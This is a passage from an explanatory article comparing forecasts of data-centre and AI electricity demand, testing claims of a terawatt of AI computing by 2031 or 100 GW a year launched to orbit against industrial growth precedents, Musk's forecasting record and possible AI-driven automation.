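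Even so, the IEA's central forecast for all data centres in 2030 has hardly moved. It was 945 TWh in April 2025, 950 TWh a year later and about 1,000 TWh in November 2026, according to Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. Spending has risen much faster than the IEA's forecast, but the agency thinks shortages of chips and electrical equipment make very fast growth before 2030 less likely. Other forecasters have changed their minds more. In December 2025 the research firm BloombergNEF forecast 106 GW of American data centre demand in 2035, up 36% from its forecast seven months earlier, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*

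### Comparing like with like

Some of these forecasts give maximum power, and others give electricity use over a year. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory published both for American data centres in December 2024. It forecast that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, an average of 37 to 66 GW. Assuming that they use half their capacity on average, it put the capacity at 74 to 132 GW.

Three forecasts of the world's data-centre capacity in 2030 nearly agree when the same conversion is applied to the IEA's energy figures. The property firm JLL counts 103 GW of data centres and expects 200 GW by 2030, according to EconoTimes' *AI Data-Center Capacity Set to Nearly Double as Grid Limits Tighten*. The IEA estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW, or 54% of the capacity JLL counts. At that ratio, the 1,000 TWh that the IEA expects in 2030 would need about 210 GW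 of capacity. McKinsey's *Data center demands*, from April 2025, gives 219 GW, the top of the range that the consulting firm had published the year before, which started at 171 GW.

| Forecaster | Published | Region | Covers | Maximum or average | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, in Kitson | November 2026 | World | All data centres | Average | 114 GW |
| JLL | 2026 | World | All data centres | Maximum | 200 GW |
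| McKinsey | April 2025 | World | All data centres | Maximum | 219 GW |
| McKinsey | April 2025 | World | AI alone | Maximum | 156 GW |
| Nishball and colleagues, upside case | June 2026 | World without China | All data centres | Maximum | up to 338 GW |
| Nishball and colleagues, base case | June 2026 | World | AI alone | Average | about 200 GW |
| RAND | January 2025 | World | AI alone | Maximum | up to 327 GW |
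| CSIS, fastest scenario | Early 2025 | United States | Generative AI | Maximum | 84 GW |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | August 2025 | United States | AI alone | Maximum | more than 50 GW |
| Lawrence Berkeley | December 2024 | United States | All data centres | Maximum | 74 to 132 GW (2028) |

The EPRI and Epoch AI forecast, which the American Public Power Association reported, started from about 5 GW of American AI capacity in mid-2025. That was probably much too low, since Epoch AI later counted about 30 GW worldwide as of the end of 2025. By December 2025, Epoch AI was assuming the United States would have 100 GW in 2030.

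Nishball and colleagues forecast far higher electricity use than the IEA does. They expect AI alone to use just under 5% of the world's electricity in 2030, or an average of about 200 GW. In an accelerated scenario they give 7%, which they equate with roughly 380 GW of continuous power, but 7% of the electricity the world is likely to generate in 2030 would be nearer 290 GW.

### Does anyone expect a terawatt by 2031?

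None of the forecasters in the table expects a terawatt by 2030. The upside case of Nishball and colleagues grows by about 40% a year and would reach 1,000 GW around 2033 or 2034 if that growth never slowed. It leaves out China, but if China's 24 GW of data centres grew just as fast, the world total in 2030 would still be only about 430 GW. RAND's top figure requires AI capacity to grow by about 60% a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025. At that pace, capacity would pass a terawatt in 2033.

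The more cautious forecasts put a terawatt decades away. McKinsey expects builders to add 31 GW of AI capacity in 2030, and at that rate reaching a terawatt would take another 25 years. In 2025 the IEA expected data centres to use around 1,200 TWh in 2035, according to Invezz's *Data centres on track to outpace Japan’s electricity usage by 2030* (2025). That is an average of 137 GW. The IEA's Lift-Off case had about 1,700 TWh in 2035, or 194 GW. The agency has since said that demand after 2030 could be higher, because investment may relieve the shortages.

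The IEA also expects investors to put about $4 trillion into data centres by 2030. At the 2026 cost of $46 billion per gigawatt for ground sites, that sum would buy 87 GW.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a more aggressive projection. It extends the growth of AI investment and finds that AI would need as much electricity in 2030 as the United States produced when the paper was written, an average of nearly 500 GW. The projection grows about fivefold every two years, so it would pass a terawatt in 2031. Aschenbrenner was illustrating where the trend led, and noted that it would take several times TSMC's output of leading-edge chips. He later started an investment fund that profits if the AI boom continues, so he has a financial interest in the forecast. But it deserves some weight, because its figures for 2026 were good.

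### How the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 turned out

Aschenbrenner projected that in 2026 the largest cluster would be about a gigawatt and worldwide AI investment would be around $500 billion. The biggest sites have reached about a gigawatt. Four American companies alone plan to spend more than $720 billion this year, though some of that is for ordinary computing.

A forecast from October 2023 was much too low. Alex de Vries, a Dutch data scientist, estimated in *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* that the AI servers Nvidia might sell in 2027 would use 85 to 134 TWh a year, or 10 to 15 GW. By Musk's estimate, the world was already producing about 20 GW of AI computing a year in March 2026. De Vries had assumed that a shortage of chip packaging capacity would hold back production until 2027, and that a server with eight processors would draw 6.5 to 10.2 kW. Eight of Nvidia's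 GB300s, with their share of the rack's other equipment, draw nearly 16 kW.

SemiAnalysis, where Nishball and colleagues work, made a better forecast in March 2024. Its *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma* predicted 96 GW of data centres worldwide in 2026, including about 40 GW for AI. The AI figure matches the best rough estimate for the end of 2026. The total was probably a little low, since the firm now counts 89 GW outside China and China has another 24 GW. However, these counts may not all measure power at the same point. RAND's estimate of 21 GW for AI in 2025 was also somewhat low compared with Epoch AI's figure of 30 GW for the end of that year.

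The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, gave a central forecast that was too high. It projected that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would together use just over 800 TWh in 2026, within a range of 620 to 1,050 TWh. Newspapers often quoted only the top of the range. The total this year will probably be around 700 TWh, with 500 to 570 TWh for data centres and perhaps 150 TWh for mining. AI still accounted for a small part of this electricity use in 2024, so even very fast growth in AI raised the total slowly. The IEA's next forecast was better, as the agency reports that data centre use grew by 17% in 2025, in line with its projection, while use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%.

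It is too early to check Lawrence Berkeley's forecast for 2028 fully. American data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024 and 56 GW in 2026, according to separate counts. If capacity grew by the same percentage over the next two years, it would reach 78 GW, near the bottom of the laboratory's range.

CSIS also considered a scenario in which the AI boom lasted only two years, like the dot-com boom, and investment peaked in 2025. Investment did not peak that year. The IEA reports that the largest technology companies spent over $400 billion in 2025, and it expected their spending to rise by another 75% in 2026.

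These earlier forecasts underestimated AI more often than they overestimated it, usually by a factor of two or less. Correcting for a similar error would raise the central forecasts for 2030 to about 400 GW. The world would reach a terawatt that year only if those forecasts were too low by a factor of almost five.

### When forecasters expected too much

The standard cautionary example is *Dig more coal—the PCs are coming*, a May 1999 Forbes article in which Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed that the internet already used 8% of American electricity. They thought computers and the internet might take half of the grid's output within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a typical computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, when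 a desktop and monitor used perhaps 150 to 200.

Investors and utilities repeated the prediction during the gas turbine boom of those years, though it was not the boom's main cause. The prediction failed completely, and American electricity use barely grew from the late 2000s until the early 2020s. Mills now runs the National Center for Energy Analytics, which forecasts large increases in gas demand from AI.

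Later forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2015 Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler expected data centres to use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, and more than 1,100 TWh even in their best case. The IEA's current forecast is lower than both, despite an AI boom that neither author foresaw. Andrae and Edler underestimated how much more efficient data centres would become. Eric Masanet and colleagues found in 2020 that computing in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only 6%. Companies had moved work from half-idle servers in their own offices to large, well-run sites with much better cooling.

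Those savings are hard to repeat because new AI sites already waste little power on cooling and their owners already keep expensive processors busy. Electricity statistics and satellite images also show the growth, whereas Huber and Mills had to guess how much power millions of computers used. Better chips and software will keep cutting the energy needed for each task, but so far customers have responded to such gains by using much more AI.

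A shortage of money could make today's forecasts too high even if people keep using more AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that in the third quarter, investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep expanding at the same rate. The IEA warns that the pace of construction will depend on whether investors still expect good returns. If lenders lent less in 2027, developers would cancel many of the sites due in 2029 and 2030, as power companies cancelled gas plants after Enron collapsed.

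## How can a claimed date for a terawatt be tested?

A reader can test a date by working out how fast each industry would have to grow and what its customers would already have to have ordered. By that test, a terawatt on Earth by the end of 2031 fails mainly because chip factories take too long to build, and launching 100 GW a year by then fails by a wider margin. The procedure has six steps:

1. Establish what the number measures: power at the racks, the site or the generator, and a total installed or an amount added each year.
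2. List everything that must be built and how much of it the world makes now. The total can't grow faster than the scarcest item unless something else can replace it.
3. Count back from the date. Subtract each item's delivery and construction time to find the last day on which someone could order it, then check whether anyone has.
4. Work out the yearly growth that the claim requires and compare it with the fastest on record.
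5. Trust deliveries more than orders, and orders more than announcements.
6. Ask what customers could get sooner by paying more, and how much sooner.

Firm plans need a much smaller discount than grid applications. American developers finished 83% of the generating capacity they had planned for 2025, but only 13% of the capacity in grid applications from 2000 to 2019 was running by the end of 2024.

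Counting back takes only subtraction. The table uses today's waiting and construction times and allows about six months to turn finished chips into working servers:

| What must be working | Time needed | Latest start for the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas plant, turbine not yet ordered | 6 to 6.5 years | Mid- to late 2025 |
| Chips from a new advanced fab | 3.5 to 5.5 years | Mid-2026 to mid-2028 |
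| Large reactor, at China's best recent pace | 5 years | End of 2026 |
| American solar farm | 3 to 6 years | End of 2025 to end of 2028 |
| Large transformer, with installation | About 3 years | End of 2028 |
| Gas engines, with installation | 15 to 24 months | End of 2029 to autumn 2030 |

It is already too late to order a heavy-duty turbine for a gas plant and have it running by the end of 2031, unless the turbine's maker expands production or another customer gives up a place in the queue.

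### How fast have industries grown before?

| Precedent | Growth | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches, 2020 to 2025 | 26 to 165 a year | 45% |
| Chinese solar additions, 2020 to 2025 | 48 to 315 GW a year | 46% |
| US military aircraft, 1940 to 1944 | about 6,000 to 96,000 a year | 100% |
| US merchant ships, 1941 to 1943 | about 1.1 to 19 million tons a year | over 300% |
| French nuclear capacity, 1975 to 1985 | about 3 to 37 GW installed | almost 30% |

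These are some of the fastest expansions in the history of heavy industry, so they are closer to a ceiling than to an average.

SpaceX could launch Falcon so often because it was already reusing boosters and because its own Starlink satellites filled most of the flights. AI satellites could fill Starship in the same way. But Falcon 9 first flew in 2010, so SpaceX needed ten years to reach 26 launches a year and another five to reach 165.

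Chinese solar grew by having thousands of crews install nearly identical panels at the same time, supplied by factories with spare capacity. When panel prices collapsed in 2023, China added about 150% more solar capacity than it had the year before. Solar farms and batteries for data centres can be scaled up in much the same way, but chips and turbine blades much less easily, because only a few companies can make them.

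The wartime figures show what a rich country can do when it stops making other things. The US government paid for new factories, rationed metals and ended the production of private cars in early 1942, which freed the car companies to build aircraft and engines. Even so, Ford's Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan, begun in 1941, had serious production problems well into 1943 and didn't reach its peak of about one aircraft an hour until 1944. AI companies could match some of that spending, but they can't order phone makers to give up their chips.

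The shipyards grew fastest because they simplified the product. Workers built the standard cargo vessel, the Liberty ship, by welding prefabricated sections into a basic hull. The first took about eight months to build, and by 1943 the average was around six weeks. Liberty ships also used old-fashioned piston steam engines, because the navy needed all the steam turbines. Data centre owners are doing much the same when they buy gas engines instead of waiting for turbines, but nobody has found a similar substitute for advanced processors.

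France decided on its large nuclear programme in 1974. One state-owned utility ordered dozens of reactors to a few standard designs from one manufacturer, and in 1981 it connected eight of them, about 7 GW, to the grid. Each reactor still took five or six years to build, so the 1974 orders produced almost nothing before 1980. Large orders placed in 2027 for anything that takes five years to build will make little difference until 2032.

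### A terawatt on Earth by the end of 2031

The claim is easier to meet if the terawatt covers data centres of every kind and means installed capacity, measured at the site. To reach it by the end of 2031, capacity would still have to grow by 62% a year from the 89 GW outside China, or by 55% a year if China's 24 GW is included. Either way, builders would have to add 350 to 385 GW in 2031 alone.

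Power would be extremely tight. If the three big turbine makers carry out their expansion plans, they will deliver about 280 GW from 2027 to 2030, early enough to be running by the end of 2031. Adding steam equipment to every plant would raise the total to 420 to 500 GW. To reach a terawatt, AI companies would need all of it, plus about four years of the world's production of solar panels and batteries. That is physically conceivable, but it would leave almost nothing for anyone else.

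Chips are further from the target. Production would have to rise from roughly 20 GW a year in early 2026 to more than 350 GW in 2031, about 80% a year. American aircraft factories grew faster than that, so the growth rate alone doesn't rule out the target, but the lead times nearly do. If each gigawatt still takes as many wafers as it does now, chipmakers would need at least 700 more of ASML's EUV lithography machines, nearly all of them installed by the end of 2030. ASML's production is already sold through 2027, so it would have to deliver more than 200 machines a year from 2028 to 2030, over four times as many as in 2025. Most of the fabs that would house them haven't been built.

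Higher prices would first increase the power supply, by drawing in more engines, panels and batteries within two or three years. They would also divert chips from phones and computers to AI, but this would add tens of gigawatts at most. Running each chip at a higher voltage would be an easy way to reach a terawatt of power use, but it would add little computing.

### 100 gigawatts a year to orbit by 2031

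American regulators have approved about 145 Starship launches a year, and SpaceX's figures require 10,000. Reaching that number in five years would take growth of about 130% a year, which is faster than wartime aircraft production grew and almost three times Falcon's growth rate. If Starship launches grew from 145 a year at Falcon's rate, there would be about 920 in 2031, carrying a total of 9 GW.

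Even that starting point is generous, because Starship flew only four times in 2026. Starting from four, the number of flights would have to grow almost fivefold every year. A new rocket's flight count can rise very quickly at first, since it can go from four to 40 in one good year, but no rocket has kept up that kind of growth.

Launching 100 GW a year would also require about 833,000 satellites a year at 120 kW each, whereas SpaceX launched roughly 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, according to Forethought. At 833,000 a year, SpaceX would use up its licence for a million satellites in about 14 months.

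Forethought has sketched a slow and a fast path to orbital computing. On the slow path, SpaceX doesn't master rapid reuse until mid-2030. By 2031 it has 18 ships that each fly once every six days, giving 1,095 launches a year and about 4 GW. On the fast path, SpaceX masters rapid reuse by 2027, four factories have built at least 48 ships by early 2028, and the fleet makes more than 10,000 launches in a year. Up to 100 GW is operating by the end of 2030.

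That figure is the total in orbit, whereas the claim is about a yearly rate. Forethought assumes much heavier satellites than SpaceX does, so each of its 1,095 launches carries only about 3.7 MW. At that load, 10,000 launches would carry 37 GW, and 100 GW a year would take about 27,000 launches a year. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030.

The fast path can also be tested early, because it requires rapid reuse in 2027 and SpaceX hasn't yet flown any ship twice. SpaceX has discussed building about 365 ships a year, which isn't absurd given that Boeing makes around 40 of its 737 airliners a month. Money can pay for more pads, ships and a second factory at the same time, but engineers can only learn how a heat shield wears by flying it, inspecting it and flying it again.

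### How good are Musk's dates?

Musk has written that he aims for dates with even odds, so half of his predictions should come true early and half late. In *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, Greenberg and Travis M. checked 43 predictions whose deadlines had passed and found that seven, or 16%, had come true on time. Two of the ten SpaceX predictions had. They left out predictions that Musk could easily make come true, so their sample leans towards hard ones, and they concede that the press may report failures more than successes.

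Musk's record looks somewhat better in a larger count. The New York Times found 602 business goals with dates in more than 69,000 of his posts and comments from 15 years, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Set 602 Business Goals in 15 Years*. About 19% were met on time, 35% were met late or never, 33% couldn't be verified, and the rest weren't due yet. Of the goals that can be graded, Musk therefore met about 35% on time. That share has been falling, from nearly three-quarters of the goals set in 2015 to less than half of those set in 2020.

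SpaceX does better if goals can be up to a year late. Of its roughly 150 goals in the same count, it met 32% within a year of the target, and 19% were more than a year late or never met (The Daily Beast, *Elon Musk’s Missed Goal Habit Is Only Getting Worse*). So among goals with a clear outcome, SpaceX met more than 60% within a year of the target. Many of these goals were probably small and near-term, unlike a hundred gigawatts a year.

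Musk's record is worst on self-driving cars. In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised robotaxis for the next year, as CNN (2019) reported with open disbelief. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes about a decade of missed dates. Tesla now offers driverless rides in parts of Texas, but most of its cars still need a driver's attention. Autonomy alone accounts for more than 60 of the 602 goals, or about a tenth of the list.

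Rockets have usually arrived, but late. New Space Economy (2026), a trade website, compared the first date announced for eight pieces of SpaceX flight hardware with the date each one flew. The typical project took 2.75 times as long as SpaceX had first said. The sample is tiny and an AI model compiled it, but the individual cases are easy to check:

- SpaceX first reflew a Falcon booster in March 2017, about nine months late.
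- Falcon Heavy, announced in 2011 for 2013, flew in February 2018.
- Starship's first orbital flight was due in summer 2021. New Space Economy counts the test of April 2023, which makes it 20 months late, but that flight never reached orbit. Starship got there in September 2026, five years late.

Five comparable rival rocket programmes, including NASA's Space Launch System and Europe's Ariane 6, took a median of 2.3 times as long as planned and were about five years late, compared with three years for SpaceX's new vehicles. Official SpaceX or NASA dates also slipped about as much as Musk's personal ones. Musk's record differs in its Mars targets, such as a cargo landing in 2022 and a crewed landing in 2024. He missed or abandoned all the Mars targets that have come due.

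The Memphis build, by contrast, was fast. xAI had the first part of Colossus running in 122 days, when a cluster of that size normally took about two years. New Space Economy compares the build time with that norm, not with a date Musk had announced, so the comparison is evidence of speed but not of good forecasting. xAI built quickly by using ordinary parts, many crews working at once and rented generators, and it didn't have to invent anything. Builders of ground data centres can use much of the same approach until they run out of equipment, but orbital data centres depend on new hardware.

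In February 2026 Musk predicted a few hundred gigawatts a year in space within five years. That would come true in late 2033 if it slipped by about 2.6 years, the average delay in New Space Economy's sample, or in late 2039 if it took 2.75 times as long as promised. Both estimates assume that it happens at all. A restated date is also a warning sign, because each restatement in three well-documented space programmes typically added more than a year.

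### Could AI and robots speed up the work itself?

Every precedent so far comes from an economy in which people did the work. If AI could run the factories and robots could do the manual labour, growth might be faster than anything on record. *The Industrial Explosion*, also from Forethought, describes how this could happen. At first, AI tells human workers what to do next and helps managers run their firms better. Later, robots build the factories that make more robots, and each generation is cheaper than the last. Forethought estimates that the number of robots might double every few years at first, and then about once a year with present manufacturing technology.

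A separate 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, calculates the economy's maximum growth rate from government statistics on what each of 398 American industries buys from the others and how much equipment it uses. If robots replaced all workers, factories ran around the clock, and all output went into producing more machines and factories, the economy could double in a little under a year. Costlier mining and fuel, along with build times, lengthen that to 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, doubling takes about 2.2 years.

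Today's economy is a poor starting point for expansion because it makes too few machines and too little metal. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to expand. With half of output reinvested and a construction delay of six months, electricity takes 4.3 years to double and then 2.3 years to double again.

Those figures can be used to test the 2031 date. If robots and AI took over every job in the United States on 1 January 2027, American electricity output would double around spring 2031. That would add an average of 500 GW, or half a terawatt, and the new factories would need much of it. The calculation could be too pessimistic, because it assumes no new technology and covers only one country. But it starts from full automation, which is a long way off in physical work. Forethought counted fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots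 ever made, while the modelled economy would need tens of millions within a few years.

AI could help sooner by directing human workers. Forethought guesses that AI might double each worker's output and triple firms' output through better management, though it considers a sixfold speed-up aggressive because new factories take time. If AI only halved the three years it takes to build and qualify a foundry for turbine blades, a foundry begun at the start of 2027 could still supply blades in mid-2028 instead of 2030.

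Critics of *The Industrial Explosion* raise several practical objections in the comments below it:

- **Reinvestment.** Forethought's estimate assumes that all output goes into making more machines. Only about 20% does today, and if that continued, growth would be five times slower, as a reply in the same discussion concedes. Higher returns would probably raise the share.
- **Energy.** A solar panel takes one to four years to produce the energy that went into making it, so a solar-powered factory can't copy itself faster than that. This limits today's panels and isn't a law of physics, but today's panels are what anyone could install by 2031.
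- **Mines.** A new mine takes more than ten years of exploration and feasibility studies, then 1.8 years of planning and permits and 2.6 years of construction. A defender answers that robots could open many mines at once. That works only where geologists have already found the ore.

The economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti expect a far smaller effect. They argue that production depends on its "weak links", the tasks that improve most slowly, and project output only 4% higher by 2040, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026). Their point applies strongly to data centres, because a site that has everything except transformers cannot run. But a part that is scarce one year can be plentiful a few years later, and AI would be most valuable wherever the shortage was worst.

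Chips could be such a link. In a discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, its author argues that chips wouldn't hold back an automated economy because they make up a small part of its equipment. Data centres are only 0.5% of output in the model's fastest-growing economy. A terawatt of AI needs far more chips than that, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

More intelligence would shorten some delays much more than others:

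| Delay | What AI could shorten | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Perfecting a chip process | The number of test batches | About three months for each batch |
| Approving a new turbine blade | Design work and defective castings | Slow cooling and months of trials |
| Making Starship reusable | Inspection and redesign | Test flights, each with its time in orbit |
| Proving that a satellite lasts five years | Finding the causes of early failures | Most of the five years |
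| Getting a permit | Studies and paperwork | Comment periods, hearings and lawsuits |

Better simulations could eliminate some of the trials, and robots could build ten fabs at once as easily as one. The remaining waits then matter more. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a two-year delay before new buildings become useful cuts the economy's growth rate by more than a third, because so much else could have grown in the meantime.

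Hearings and lawsuits may be the hardest delays to shorten, since they come from people who oppose the project. By mid-2025, local resistance had blocked or delayed more than $98 billion of American data centre projects, according to an industry tracker that Forethought cites. Faster construction by robots would give residents more to object to. Satellites would avoid neighbours' objections and need approval from only a few federal agencies, but Forethought warns that a hundredfold increase in launches could also provoke opposition.
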